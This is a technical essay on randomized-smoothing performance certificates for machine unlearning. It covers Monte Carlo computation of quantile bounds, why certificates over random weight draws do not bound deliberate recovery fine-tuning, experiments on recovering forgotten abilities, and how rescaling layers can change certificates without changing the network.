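Exact methods work with fewer networks than smoothing does. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, describe an earlier attempt to use integer programming to find the smallest change of weights that removes a certain behaviour from a network. It handled a network with 150 hidden neurons for recognising handwritten digits, whereas Bansal and colleagues used smoothing on ResNet-18. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that exact methods restrict the architecture and require changes to training, while smoothing works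 with almost any network.

Computing the bound requires evaluating the model many times. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same Gaussian formula for photographs and puts the usual number of network runs at around 2,000 per photograph. With noise in the weights, each run is a full evaluation on the forget set.

The theorem requires Gaussian noise with the same σ in every weight, and a shift measured by Euclidean distance. The shift v must also be independent of the noise κ, so someone may choose v with complete knowledge of the network and the forgotten data, but not after seeing κ.

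Another drawback of this generality is that a network ruined by unlearning will get an excellent bound, because it will score badly on trucks throughout its neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar case, a classifier that gives every input the same label with a constant probability of 0.75. Smoothing certifies all its answers, though most of them may be wrong. The bound covers only the forgotten data, so a developer has to measure separately whether the network can still recognise anything else.

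### The lower half

Shifting the centre can also lower a quantile, and the same reasoning limits by how much. Let q̲ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − η/σ) and

L = sup{t : Pr[A(θ + κ) ≤ t] ≤ q̲}.

This is the q̲-quantile at the delivered weights, with "sup" picking out the upper end of the range because scores may come in steps. For every v shorter than η,

h_q(θ + v) ≥ L.

With q = 0.9 and η = σ, q̲ is Φ(0.28) ≈ 0.61. So the 0.9-quantile at any centre less than σ from the delivered weights lies between the 0.61-quantile and the 0.989-quantile at the delivered weights.

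For the proof, take any score t below L. Before the shift, a noisy copy scores at most t with probability at most q̲. The set that gains the most probability from a shift is again a half-space, now on the side the centre moves towards. Its probability rises from q̲ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̲) + ‖v‖₂/σ), which is still less than q if ‖v‖₂ < η. So no score below L can be the q-quantile of the shifted model.

Zhang and colleagues include both the upper and lower bounds in their theorem on unlearning. They cite Wang and colleagues for the proof, but that paper states and proves only the upper bound. The lower bound comes from Chiang and colleagues, who write out the proof for the upper bound and remark that the proof for the lower bound is similar.

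Zhang and colleagues also present both halves as statements about a single randomly drawn network, each true "with probability no less than q". This is right for the upper bound and wrong for the lower one. The last step of the proof shows that a noisy copy of the shifted model scores at most t with probability at most q, for every t below L. It follows that

Pr[A(θ + v + κ) < L] ≤ q, and so Pr[A(θ + v + κ) ≥ L] ≥ 1 − q.

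With q = 0.9, the lower bound on a single draw therefore has a guaranteed probability of only 10%.

The case η = 0 confirms this. With no shift, q̲ equals q, and L is the model's own 0.9-quantile. Zhang and colleagues' wording would then mean that at least 90% of the noisy copies score at or above L, but when scores vary continuously, only 10% do. At the median the discrepancy disappears, because q and 1 − q are both 0.5.

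Using 1 − q in place of q for the lower bound fixes the error. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, the level becomes Φ(−1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.011. A single draw then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or above the 0.011-quantile and at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the 0.989-quantile, so it has at least an 80% chance of doing both.

The mistake doesn't affect a developer who wants to show that an ability is gone, because that requires only the upper half. The lower half can be used to show that unlearning has failed. If L is 70% for q = 0.9, then around every centre within the radius, at least one in ten noisy copies scores 70% or more on the forgotten data.

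### From pixels to weights

*Randomized smoothing* is adding Gaussian noise in order to prove something about a network. Over seven years, researchers changed both what they added the noise to and what they bounded.

| Work | Noise added to | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Pixels of a photograph | How far someone must alter the photograph to change the most frequent label |
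| Chiang and colleagues | Pixels of a photograph | Median position of each edge of the boxes drawn around objects, from both sides |
| Bansal and colleagues | Weights of a watermarked network | Median accuracy on the watermark photographs, from below |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights of a network trained on altered data | High quantile of accuracy on clean data, from above |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weights of an unlearned network | Quantile of performance on the forgotten data, from both sides |

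Smoothing was originally studied as a defence against adversarial examples, which are photographs altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. Stronger attacks kept breaking the proposed defences, so researchers wanted a proof that a defence would hold. Some of the first proofs for smoothing used inequalities from differential privacy, but the radii within which they guaranteed the classifier's prediction were smaller than necessary.

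Cohen and colleagues obtained the largest possible radius with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Their classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of a photograph. If that label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no alteration of length less than

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For alterations of length up to 0.5, the classifier was provably right on 49% of the test photographs, and for lengths up to 3 on 12%. A length of 1 is enough to change ten pixels by 80 brightness levels out of 255.

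The argument also applies to noise added to things other than pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states it for any yes-or-no function and any smoothing distribution, and applies it to attacks that change training labels.

Chiang and colleagues extended smoothing from labels to numbers. Their object detectors draw boxes around objects in a photograph, and the position of a box edge may have no known limits. A bound on its mean can then be useless, because a single extreme value could move the mean any distance. So they took the median of each coordinate over noisy copies of the photograph and bounded it above and below. On 500 photographs, the smoothed detector had a precision (the share of its boxes that were correct) of 89.30%. They could prove a precision of 63.13% for alterations of length up to 0.1 and 28.86% for lengths up to 0.36.

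Bansal and colleagues took the step that matters most for unlearning by adding the noise to the weights instead of the photographs. They studied watermarks, which let owners recognise a stolen network. The owner trains the network to give peculiar answers on a secret set of photographs, such as labelling certain dogs as cats, and a thief tries to train these answers away. The owner wants the network to retain particular data, which is the reverse of unlearning, and the lower half of the theorem fits this aim. At the median, q̲ is Φ(−η/σ), or about 0.16 for η = σ. If no more than 16% of the noisy copies score below 80% on the secret photographs, their median score stays at 80% or above however the thief shifts the weights within a distance of σ.

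They concede that it is not completely realistic to assume a thief can move the weights only a fixed distance. But they report that longer training and larger training steps both removed watermarks faster and moved the weights further. This suggests that distance is a reasonable measure of an attack's strength, at least when the attacker uses ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues shifted the emphasis to the upper half, because they wanted to limit how well anyone could do on clean photographs after training on altered ones. They had found that fine-tuning such a network on 5–10% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs raised its accuracy from around 10% to nearly 80%, while changing its weights only slightly. Since they could not inspect networks that strangers might train, they trained one themselves and computed the bound around it. The bound covers a stranger's network only if its weights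 come from a Gaussian whose centre lies within η of the weights of their own network. The owner of the photographs has no way to check whether this is true.

This difficulty largely goes away in unlearning, because the developer has the unlearned model and can centre the noise on its actual weights. Zhang and colleagues apply the bound to that model, with the forgotten data as the test set.

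## Computing the certificate by Monte Carlo

The theorem bounds every shifted model by a single number, the q̄-quantile of the delivered model's noisy scores. An analyst can estimate this number by the Monte Carlo method, scoring randomly drawn noisy copies of the model and reporting a value high enough to allow for sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues describe the computation in one sentence: specify q and η, then find the corresponding confidence interval for the noisy scores by Monte Carlo. The details of this computation determine how large a radius anyone can certify.

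### The procedure

1. Choose the quantile level q, the shift radius η, the smoothing noise σ, the number of copies n and the acceptable failure rate α.
2. Calculate q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ).
3. Find the smallest whole number k, from 1 to n, for which Pr[Binomial(n, q̄) ≤ k − 1] ≥ 1 − α. Here Binomial(n, q̄) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q̄. If no k qualifies, stop without a bound.
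4. Make n copies of the model, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of each, and score each copy on the forget set.
5. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and report the k-th.

The reported score B, together with q, η, σ and the confidence 1 − α, is a *performance certificate*. It means that, with confidence 1 − α, for every noise centre within distance η of the original, at least a fraction q of the noisy copies around that centre score B or less.

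In this statement, the level q describes networks that someone might draw in future, while α is the risk that the analyst's own sample was misleading. Drawing more copies reduces the risk of a misleading sample, but with q = 0.9, even a perfect estimate of the quantile would allow one network in ten to score above it.

The analyst has to make the choices in step 1 before seeing any scores. If each run has a 1% chance of giving too low a bound, an analyst who makes twenty runs and publishes the lowest bound has up to an 18% chance of publishing a false bound. The analyst can legitimately try several values of σ if they divide α among them. For five values, each run gets α = 0.002.

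The noise also has to cover every weight that someone might change. If the analyst adds no noise to the constants in the last layer, the certificate doesn't apply to a network in which someone has raised the "truck" constant, and raising it is the easiest way to restore the truck classifier in the earlier example.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about the score A, so A can include further processing, such as rounding each noisy copy to 4 bits before testing it. The certificate then bounds the performance of the rounded networks, which matters to a developer who expects users to compress the model.

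### Why the k-th score is high enough

Let T be the true q̄-quantile, h_q̄(θ). The reported score, which is the k-th smallest, is too low only if it falls below T, and this requires at least k of the n copies to score below T.

By the definition of the quantile, a noisy copy scores below T with probability at most q̄. The copies are independent, so the number that score below T behaves like a binomial count with success probability q̄ or less. Therefore

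Pr[k-th smallest score < T] ≤ Pr[Binomial(n, q̄) ≥ k] = 1 − Pr[Binomial(n, q̄) ≤ k − 1] ≤ α.

The last inequality is the condition that determined k. The argument holds for any distribution of scores, even if they bunch at 0%, come in steps, or split into a large group near 0% and a small one near 97%, and it doesn't require n to be large. This is a standard way to bound a quantile with a given confidence, using the k-th smallest value of a sample, which statisticians call its k-th *order statistic*.

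### A run with 1,000 copies

Take q = 0.9, η = σ, n = 1,000 and α = 0.01. Then q̄ is about 0.9887. If the scores have a continuous distribution, about 1.13% of noisy copies score above the true q̄-quantile, so a sample of 1,000 should contain about 11 of them.

The natural estimate, the 989th score from the bottom (the twelfth-highest), is below the true quantile about 55% of the time. This happens whenever the sample contains 11 or fewer copies from the top 1.13%.

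The fourth-highest score is too low only if the sample contains three or fewer such copies, which has a probability of 0.4%. The fifth-highest score has a 1.2% probability of being too low, which is slightly above α. So k = 997, and the analyst reports the fourth-highest score.

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for the same task, but its loop and sum seem to differ from this rule. Someone writing their own code can test it on the example, whose settings should give 997.

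The safety margin can put the certificate far above the true quantile, as it does for the truck network. With the constant 2.29σ below the threshold, only 1.1% of noisy copies score 97%, so the true 0.9887-quantile is 0%. But a sample of 1,000 copies will almost certainly contain at least four that score 97%, which makes the certificate 97%. For a 90% chance of a 0% certificate, the constant would have to be about 2.9σ below the threshold. With 10,000 copies, the certificate is roughly the 89th-highest score, and about 2.4σ is enough for the same 90% chance.

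### The ceiling on the radius

As η grows, q̄ approaches 1 and the rule picks a score nearer the top of the sample. Once it has reached the highest score it can go no further. Setting k = n in the condition gives

1 − q̄ⁿ ≥ 1 − α, or q̄ⁿ ≤ α.

The left-hand side of the last inequality is the probability that all n copies fall below the quantile, in which case even the highest score is too low. Substituting the formula for q̄ gives a limit on the radius:

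η/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) − Φ⁻¹(q).

For n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and q = 0.9, the limit is 2.60 − 1.28 = 1.32. The next table uses the same q and α.

| Shift radius η | Score to report from 1,000 copies | Fewest copies that give any bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about the 79th-highest | 44 |
| 0.5σ | about the 24th-highest | 121 |
| σ | fourth-highest | 407 |
| 1.32σ | highest | about 1,000 |
| 2σ | none | about 9,000 |
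| 3σ | none | about 500,000 |
| 5σ | none | about 27 billion |

At 1,000 copies an hour, sampling takes nine hours for a radius of 2σ, three weeks for 3σ and about 3,000 years for 5σ. The right-hand column gives only the minimum number of copies. With that number, the certificate is the highest score in the sample, so one unusually good network determines it.

If there are too few samples for the requested radius, the procedure gives no bound, an outcome called *abstention*. Abstention depends only on q, η, σ, α and n, so the analyst can predict it before scoring any copies, and it gives no information about the model. For accuracy, the analyst could always report the trivial bound of 100% instead.

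Smoothing a classifier's input is different because the certificate also depends on the votes of the noisy copies. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the network 2,000 times per ImageNet photograph, using 50 runs to find the most frequent label and 1,950 to certify it. With noise of 0.5 in the pixels, they could certify 70% of the photographs against alterations of length 0.14. The votes for the other 30% were too divided to certify at that radius. They point out that a photograph without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable.

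With 1,000 noisy copies, the lower half of the theorem can establish widespread failure over almost three times the radius at which the upper half can establish success. To show that unlearning failed, an analyst needs a lower confidence bound on the q̲-quantile, where q̲ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − η/σ). For q = 0.9 and η = σ, this bound is about the 575th of the 1,000 scores, counted from the bottom. For the same q, the lowest score is a valid bound for radii up to about 3.89σ. If the lowest score is 70%, then around every centre closer than 3.89σ, at least one noisy network in ten scores 70% or more.

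### Where to spend the samples

The inequality for the radius works like a budget:

Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ ≤ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For 1,000 copies at 99% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.60, which the analyst divides between the level q and the radius. The median (q = 0.5) uses none of it and leaves a radius of 2.60σ. The radius falls to 1.32σ at q = 0.9 and 0.28σ at q = 0.99. At q = 0.999, there is no bound even for the delivered weights.

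This is awkward because the remaining radius is only 0.03σ at q = 0.995, the level that exposed the truck classifier in the earlier example.

The budget grows slowly with the number of copies. At q = 0.9, the limit rises from 1.32σ for 1,000 copies to 2.03σ for 10,000, 2.63σ for 100,000 and 3.15σ for a million, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the limit for 1,000 copies only from 1.32σ to 1.18σ, so there is little reason to accept a high risk of a false certificate.

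The remaining way to cover a longer distance is to increase σ. The limit is proportional to σ, so doubling σ doubles the distance without requiring more copies. In the recovery experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the weights moved by up to 0.4 or 0.8. To cover those distances with 1,000 copies at q = 0.9, an analyst needs σ of at least 0.30 or 0.60, respectively.

Noise with σ = 0.30 is large for an ordinary network. A common rule for setting starting weights gives those in the widest layers of a ResNet-18 a standard deviation of about 0.02. The noise is about 15 times as large and may overwhelm whatever the layer has learned. The analyst could choose σ = 0.01 instead, but 1,000 copies would then cover a distance of only 0.013. Covering a distance of 0.4 with σ = 0.01 would take at least 10^370 copies.

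The noise level σ is the hardest parameter to choose. If σ is small, the noisy networks resemble the delivered one, but the certificate covers only a tiny distance around it. A larger σ extends the certificate to a useful distance, but the noise may be strong enough that the networks no longer work. The certificate will then be low whether or not the model has forgotten anything, so an analyst should also report how the noisy copies perform on the retained data.

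### Starting from a limit on the score

A developer may already know the highest acceptable score, such as 15% for a truck classifier. The analyst can then fix that limit and compute the largest radius η for which the samples support it, instead of choosing η and computing a bound on the score.

The analyst counts how many of the n copies score 15% or less and calculates a lower confidence bound p on the true share of such copies. The usual formula for this comes from Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson, who published it in 1934. The certified radius is then

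η = σ · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

provided that p is greater than q. If all 1,000 copies meet the limit, p is 0.9954 at 99% confidence and the radius is 1.32σ for q = 0.9, the same as before. If three copies exceed 15%, p falls to about 0.990 and the radius to about 1.04σ.

This version has the practical advantage that only the 15% limit, σ, n and α have to be fixed before sampling. The resulting p determines every pair of q and η that satisfies the formula, so the developer can publish a whole curve from one set of copies at no extra risk. However, abstention now depends on the network as well as the settings. If too many copies exceed the limit, p is no greater than q and there is no radius to report.

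Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, use the same calculation to detect re-uploaded images. Their system adds noise to a stored image and a new upload, compares them repeatedly and takes the majority answer. It certifies a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence bound on the probability of that answer. This is the formula above with q = 0.5, which makes Φ⁻¹(q) zero. They obtained radii of about 0.3, measured in pixels.

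### From a test sample to all trucks

The certificate covers only the photographs on which the analyst scored the copies. If the analyst used all 5,000 forgotten trucks, no correction is needed to bound how well a model does on those trucks. But a developer who wants to remove an ability cares about trucks in general. The test photographs are only a sample of these, and a network may by chance do worse on them than on other trucks.

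Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits this error. Take one fixed network and m photographs drawn independently from some larger population. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of photographs,

accuracy on the population ≤ accuracy on the sample + √[ln(1/β) / (2m)].

The analyst adds the last term to B. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test photographs of trucks, so with β = 0.01 the correction is 4.8 percentage points, and a certificate of 15% becomes 19.8%. Reducing the correction to one point would take about 23,000 photographs. The extra chance of failure, β, also lowers the guarantee for a single randomly drawn network from 90% to 89%. This is in addition to the risk α that the certificate itself is wrong.

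The inequality requires photographs that had no part in producing the network, so to bound performance on trucks in general, the developer needs fresh photographs rather than the forget set. The original model trained on the forget set, and the unlearning algorithm usually used it too, so the algorithm may have made the network worse on those photographs than on other trucks. The shift v must not depend on the fresh photographs either, so the bound does not cover an attacker who fine-tunes the network on them.

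Hoeffding's formula also gives a loose bound when scores are low, because it allows for the variance of a network that is right half the time. If B is 0% on 1,000 fresh photographs, the Clopper-Pearson formula limits population accuracy to 0.46%, compared with 4.8% from Hoeffding's.

The correction can also save computation. To certify performance on all 5,000 forgotten truck photographs with 1,000 copies of the network, an analyst has to run five million classifications. Scoring the copies on a random 500 of the photographs reduces this to half a million but adds 6.8 points to the bound. The correction now treats the forget set as the population from which the 500 photographs are sampled. It remains valid even though the network was trained on the forget set, because the analyst picks the 500 at random after the weights are final.

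Other shortcuts are less helpful. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most certificates with a faster test, which they tune on a set of sample inputs. Besides the runs that find the label, each new photograph then needs one network run instead of 1,950. But the guarantee holds only on average over many photographs, not for each one, and a developer with one unlearned model has no large collection of similar models to average over.

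### The certificates computed so far

Wang and colleagues computed the certificates most relevant to unlearning, but for networks that were trained on altered photographs and had not unlearned anything. Zhang and colleagues state the bound for unlearned models but give no computed value with it.

Wang and colleagues centred smoothing noise of σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.8 on a *surrogate*, their own stand-in for the networks that other people might train. For 1,000 copies, q = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the limit of 1.32σ is a distance of 0.33 for the weaker noise and 1.06 for the stronger. This limit explains where their published tables stop, since larger radii would have led to abstention.

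Some surrogates were trained with noise in their weights so that they learned to work despite it. Their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 10% to 16%. Guessing among the ten classes gives 10%, so these figures could not have been much lower.

Training the surrogate with weight noise makes the test more demanding. An ordinary surrogate may collapse when its weights are perturbed, and its certificate will then be low for reasons unrelated to the altered photographs. A surrogate that tolerates noise is more likely to reveal what a network can learn from them. An analyst certifying an unlearned model cannot use this method, because the noise has to be centred on the model that the developer will deliver. Training a more tolerant version would produce a different model with its own certificate.

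The computation took about one GPU-hour for CIFAR and 26.4 GPU-hours for ImageNet, which is practical for an image classifier. For a language model with billions of weights, a developer would have to run each of the 1,000 copies on the whole test, and repeat the process for each value of σ they wanted to compare.

Even where the result takes little compute, it may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, acknowledge that certified values of this kind can be well below the accuracy a network trained on the altered data can achieve.

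## Random draws and deliberately chosen weights

A performance certificate covers networks that come about in two steps. Someone shifts the delivered weights θ by a vector v no longer than η, and then Gaussian noise κ moves them again. If B is the certified score, then for every permitted v,

Pr[A(θ + v + κ) ≤ B] ≥ q.

It is tempting to drop the noise and conclude that

A(θ + v) ≤ B for every v with ‖v‖₂ ≤ η.

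This *worst-case claim* is the same as M(η) ≤ B. It would settle whether forgetting is shallow within that distance, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Recovery fine-tuning ends at the shifted weights θ + v, and an attacker has no reason to add noise to those weights if they already give a good truck classifier.

The literature makes it easy to confuse random draws with deliberately chosen weights. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for any weights "drawn from" a set defined by Gaussians with permitted centres. Since a Gaussian can produce any weight vector, an ordinary set defined this way contains all of them, so the statement is true only of random draws. They then take a smaller bound to mean that the forgotten knowledge is harder to recover. Wang and colleagues go further in their introduction and describe their bound as an upper limit on what recovery fine-tuning can achieve.

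In earlier uses of smoothing this gap did little harm, because whoever relied on the guarantee also controlled the noise. The image classifier of Cohen and colleagues and the object detector of Chiang and colleagues use noisy copies of the input to produce their answers. In the scheme of Bansal and colleagues, an owner who suspects theft obtains the suspect network's weights, adds noise to several copies and uses their median score as evidence. Cullen and colleagues describe smoothing as turning the original model into a smoothed one, which then receives the certificate. After unlearning, however, the attacker picks the final weights and can leave the noise out.

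### A model with one weight

Suppose a developer delivers a model with a single weight, set to 0. The model scores 1 on the forgotten data if the weight lies between 0.495 and 0.505, and 0 otherwise. An analyst certifies the model with σ = 1, η = 0.5 and q = 0.9.

The level q̄ is Φ(1.28 + 0.5) ≈ 0.963. Noise around 0 has only a 0.35% chance of landing in the window, so the 0.963-quantile of the score is 0. With 1,000 copies, only three or four should land in the window, and the analyst reports about the 24th-highest score, so the certificate is 0 even after allowing for sampling error.

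The theorem holds in this example. Even if the centre moves to 0.5, the middle of the window, a weight drawn with Gaussian noise around it lands inside the window only 0.40% of the time. But the weight 0.5 itself is within the permitted distance and scores 1. M(0.5) is therefore 1, while the certificate is 0, the largest possible gap.

With enough copies, raising q to 0.99 would detect this window but still miss one a tenth as wide. The network with the lowered "truck" constant is different because its high-scoring region extends indefinitely in one direction. If the centre moves far enough that way, a large share of the noise falls inside the region. A certificate can rule out high-scoring regions that contain a substantial share of the noise, but it can miss any region that contains less.

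### The same gap with 11 million weights

With one weight, the high-scoring window had to be narrow for the noise to be unlikely to land in it, but with 11 million weights, even an enormous high-scoring region can be that unlikely to be hit.

Noise in d weights has a length close to σ√d. Its squared length is a sum of d independent squares, so for large d the length varies little, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2. For σ = 0.25 and 11 million weights, the length is about 829, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Almost every noisy copy therefore lies between 828 and 830 from the centre. The probability that a copy lies within distance 1 of the centre is about 10 to the power of minus 30 million.

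The distances certified so far are tiny in comparison. Wang and colleagues certified distances up to η = 0.30 with σ = 0.25, and up to η = 1 with σ = 0.8, where the shell lies about 2,650 from the centre. Under the common rule for starting weights, the weight vector of a new ResNet-18 has a length of roughly 100, and the noise at σ = 0.25 is about eight times as long.

The theorem can still relate one centre to another, because a short shift moves the shell only slightly and most random draws land where they could have landed before the shift. But it only compares one shell with another, and the weights an attacker would choose are at the centre of a shell, where random draws almost never land.

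A network could classify 97% of the forgotten trucks correctly at every point within distance 800 of the delivered weights, and none beyond. Nearly all its noisy copies would land beyond 828 and score 0%, both before and after any shift of length 1. The certificate would therefore be 0%, although every network the attacker can reach would score 97%. An ordinary evaluation of the delivered weights would expose this model, but not one that scored 0% at exactly those weights and 97% at all other points within distance 800.

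Conversely, if a network scores 0% everywhere within distance 800 and 97% beyond, its certificate is 97%, but an attacker limited to distance 1 can recover nothing. So neither a low nor a high certificate determines M(η). Real networks are less contrived than these examples, and experiments are needed to show whether their noisy copies resemble the weights an attacker would find.

### Recovery from certified networks

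Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on networks trained on altered photographs. They fine-tuned each network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and, whenever the weights moved beyond a set distance, brought them back to it. They used a fifth of the clean training set in one version, and in the other they used the same clean test photographs they scored the network on, to approximate the best accuracy available within that distance.

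They did this for two of their surrogates, the networks at the centre of the certified noise. One was trained normally. The other was trained with noise in its weights, and its altered photographs came from a method designed to keep accuracy low among noisy copies of the network. They also attacked separate classifiers trained normally on each kind of altered data.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | After training on a fifth of the clean training set | After training on the test photographs |
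|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | under 15% | nearly 60% | over 85% |
| Surrogate trained with weight noise | 10.68% | 12.98% | 15.31% |
| Normal classifier, first kind of altered data | 11.89% | 78.55% | 100% |
| Normal classifier, noise-resistant altered data | 11.62% | 72.37% | 99.55% |

The surrogates' weights could move by up to 2. For the normal classifiers, most of the recovery happened within a distance of 1.

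The ordinary surrogate's published certificate at distance 1 was 9.02%, with σ = 0.8. The recovery used twice that distance, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But the certificate fails as a worst-case bound even without an attack. Wang and colleagues subtracted 4.72 points from the ordinary surrogate's results to compare accuracy gains between surrogates that started at different levels. Without that adjustment, the certificate is 13.74%, which is lower than the 14.68% the surrogate scored with its weights unchanged.

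This is a milder form of the imaginary ball. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of almost zero, the unadjusted certificate is 10.41%, so at least nine in ten noisy copies performed close to chance. The noise had destroyed what little the surrogate had learned about clean photographs, so a certificate computed from those copies cannot show how well the intact network could perform after careful fine-tuning.

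Wang and colleagues call the difference between the certificate and the best achievable accuracy a "tightness gap" and hope to narrow it with better surrogates. These certificates lie below the accuracy that fine-tuning reached, but the term suggests a valid, loose upper bound, which would lie above it.

The surrogate trained with weight noise is the best evidence for the certificate. Its unadjusted certificate at distance 1 was 14.40%, and the strongest recovery at distance 2 reached only 15.31%, so random and deliberate changes to its weights had similar effects. The surrogates also differed on CIFAR-100, where the best recovery was 13.69% for the ordinary one and 1.40% for the one trained with noise.

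However, the normal classifier trained on the same kind of altered data lacked this resistance, and fine-tuning restored that classifier to 72.37%. An unlearned model is probably closer to this classifier than to the special surrogate, because developers rarely train with such strong noise in the weights. A low certificate for an ordinary unlearned model would therefore be weak evidence that fine-tuning cannot restore it.

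Experiments on language models also suggest that protecting against random weight changes only partly protects against deliberate ones. Fan and colleagues compared unlearning optimized against the worst nearby weight change with unlearning that averages over Gaussian changes. After unlearning, all their models answered about 26% of hazardous biology questions correctly. The researchers then trained each model on 20 forgotten examples.

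| Unlearning method | Accuracy after one pass | After two passes | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 43% | 60% | 63% |
| NPO with random changes | 35% | 54% | 58% |
| NPO with worst-case changes | 30% | 37% | 41% |

Preparing for random changes lowered accuracy by 8 points after one pass and 5 after three, while preparing for the worst change lowered it by 13 and 22 points. The comparison depends on how strong a change each method prepared for, and with 40 examples and a single pass the two protected models tied at 50%. Bansal and colleagues also found that their watermarks, trained with weight noise, resisted removal better than earlier ones even when the owner tested the network without noise, a case their certificate does not cover.

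### Separate training runs

Wang and colleagues also tried to find out whether someone else's network would fall within the certified set around their surrogate. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the same altered data, but varied the starting weights, the order of the photographs and the random image changes. The weight-by-weight differences between the networks averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

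They describe the certified set as an infinite mixture of Gaussians, one around every permitted centre. With σ = 0.25 and η = 1, they argue, the mixture has plenty of probability within 0.5 of the surrogate's value for each weight. A typical difference of 0.01 is well inside that range, so they conclude that the set can cover separate training runs. (With that σ, certifying a radius of 1 would take about 70 million copies at q = 0.9. They drew 1,000.)

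The argument looks at one weight at a time. Across 11 million weights, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of

0.01 × √11,000,000 ≈ 33.

The distance of 33 is far more than the permitted shift of 1, so another run's weights can't serve as the centre of the noise. It is also far less than 829, so they don't look like a draw of the noise either. The probability that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 lands within 33 of its centre is about 10 to the power of minus 13 million. Each weight, taken alone, would be unremarkable as a random draw, just as each toss is in a run of 11 million heads. For a distance of 33 to fall within the certified radius, with 1,000 copies and q = 0.9, σ would have to be about 25.

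A difference of 0.01 also does not necessarily mean that the networks are alike, because two unrelated sets of weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.007, would differ by about as much. To judge similarity, one would have to compare the differences with the size of the weights.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the mixture gives every region of weight space some probability, so any trained classifier has a nonzero chance of being drawn. But this is equally true of a classifier with perfect accuracy. The certificate allows up to 10% of draws to exceed the bound, so a network with a probability of 10 to the power of minus 13 million can exceed it without violating the certificate.

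The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuned copy of an unlearned model. In the recovery experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the weights moved by 0.4 or 0.8, so the recovered networks lie deep inside the shell where random draws concentrate.

### Identical networks with different certificates

Euclidean distance has another weakness as a measure of change, because the same network can have many different sets of weights. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So if one layer has weights θ₁ and the next has weights θ₂,

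(θ₂/α) · ReLU(αθ₁x) = θ₂ · ReLU(θ₁x)

for every input x. The network behaves exactly as before, though its weights may have moved a long way.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact to challenge a popular explanation that some networks do well on new data because training led them to flat regions, where small changes to the weights make little difference. They proved that a network in a flat region has an exact equivalent with arbitrarily steep surroundings. One construction shrinks the first layer until its total length is ε and enlarges the next layer to compensate. A move of length ε can then set the entire first layer to zero, after which the network gives the same output for every input.

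The same construction can manipulate a certificate. Take a network that classifies 94% of a forgotten random tenth of CIFAR-10 correctly. Someone could shrink one layer until the smoothing noise overwhelms it, and enlarge the next. The delivered network would still score 94%, but its noisy copies would be guessing, and the certificate would fall towards 10%. An attacker who holds the weights could reverse the change with one multiplication per layer. (With only trucks in the forget set, this could backfire, because a ruined network that calls everything a truck scores 100%.)

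Networks with batch normalisation can be rescaled even more freely. Batch normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's outputs and divides them by their spread, which cancels any change of scale. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that one can therefore rescale a layer followed by batch normalisation without compensating in the next layer. At test time, the network uses stored averages and spreads, which also need rescaling. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation follows every convolutional layer, and the convolutional layers contain all but about 15,000 of the 11 million weights.

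If every layer had this property, then for any positive number c,

A(cθ + cκ) = A(θ + κ).

The left-hand side is the score of the rescaled network under noise with standard deviation cσ, so the certificate for θ with noise σ and radius η is also valid for cθ with noise cσ and radius cη. Multiplying the weights by 100 would turn a certified radius of 0.33 into one of 33 without changing the bound on the score or what the network does, so a radius means little without the size of the weights.

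This complicates the good result for the surrogate trained with weight noise. A normalised network can learn to tolerate noise just by growing larger weights, which makes a move of length 2 a smaller relative change. If that happened here, the surrogate may have resisted recovery partly because the attack could change it so little. Comparing the lengths of the surrogates' weight vectors would help settle this.

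Distance still matters to attackers despite the objection. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* also reports that rescaling a layer can make gradients so large that further training pushes the network out of its current region. Two networks that behave identically can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning. A limit on distance may still describe an attacker who fine-tunes the delivered weights with a standard recipe, but a more careful attacker can rescale them first.

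### Fixing the scale

One remedy is to agree on a standard form, for instance by scaling every normalised layer to length 1 before adding noise. Developers could then no longer improve a certificate by rescaling whole layers, and radii would be comparable across networks of the same architecture. Anyone measuring how far an attacker had moved the weights would first have to put the original and altered networks into this form.

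Research on flatness offers a more cautious version. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) measures how steeply the loss curves around a network and takes the lowest value over all ways of rescaling its layers. The corresponding certificate would use the highest bound over all rescalings, which would be demanding because each rescaling could require its own noisy copies and its own share of the failure rate α.

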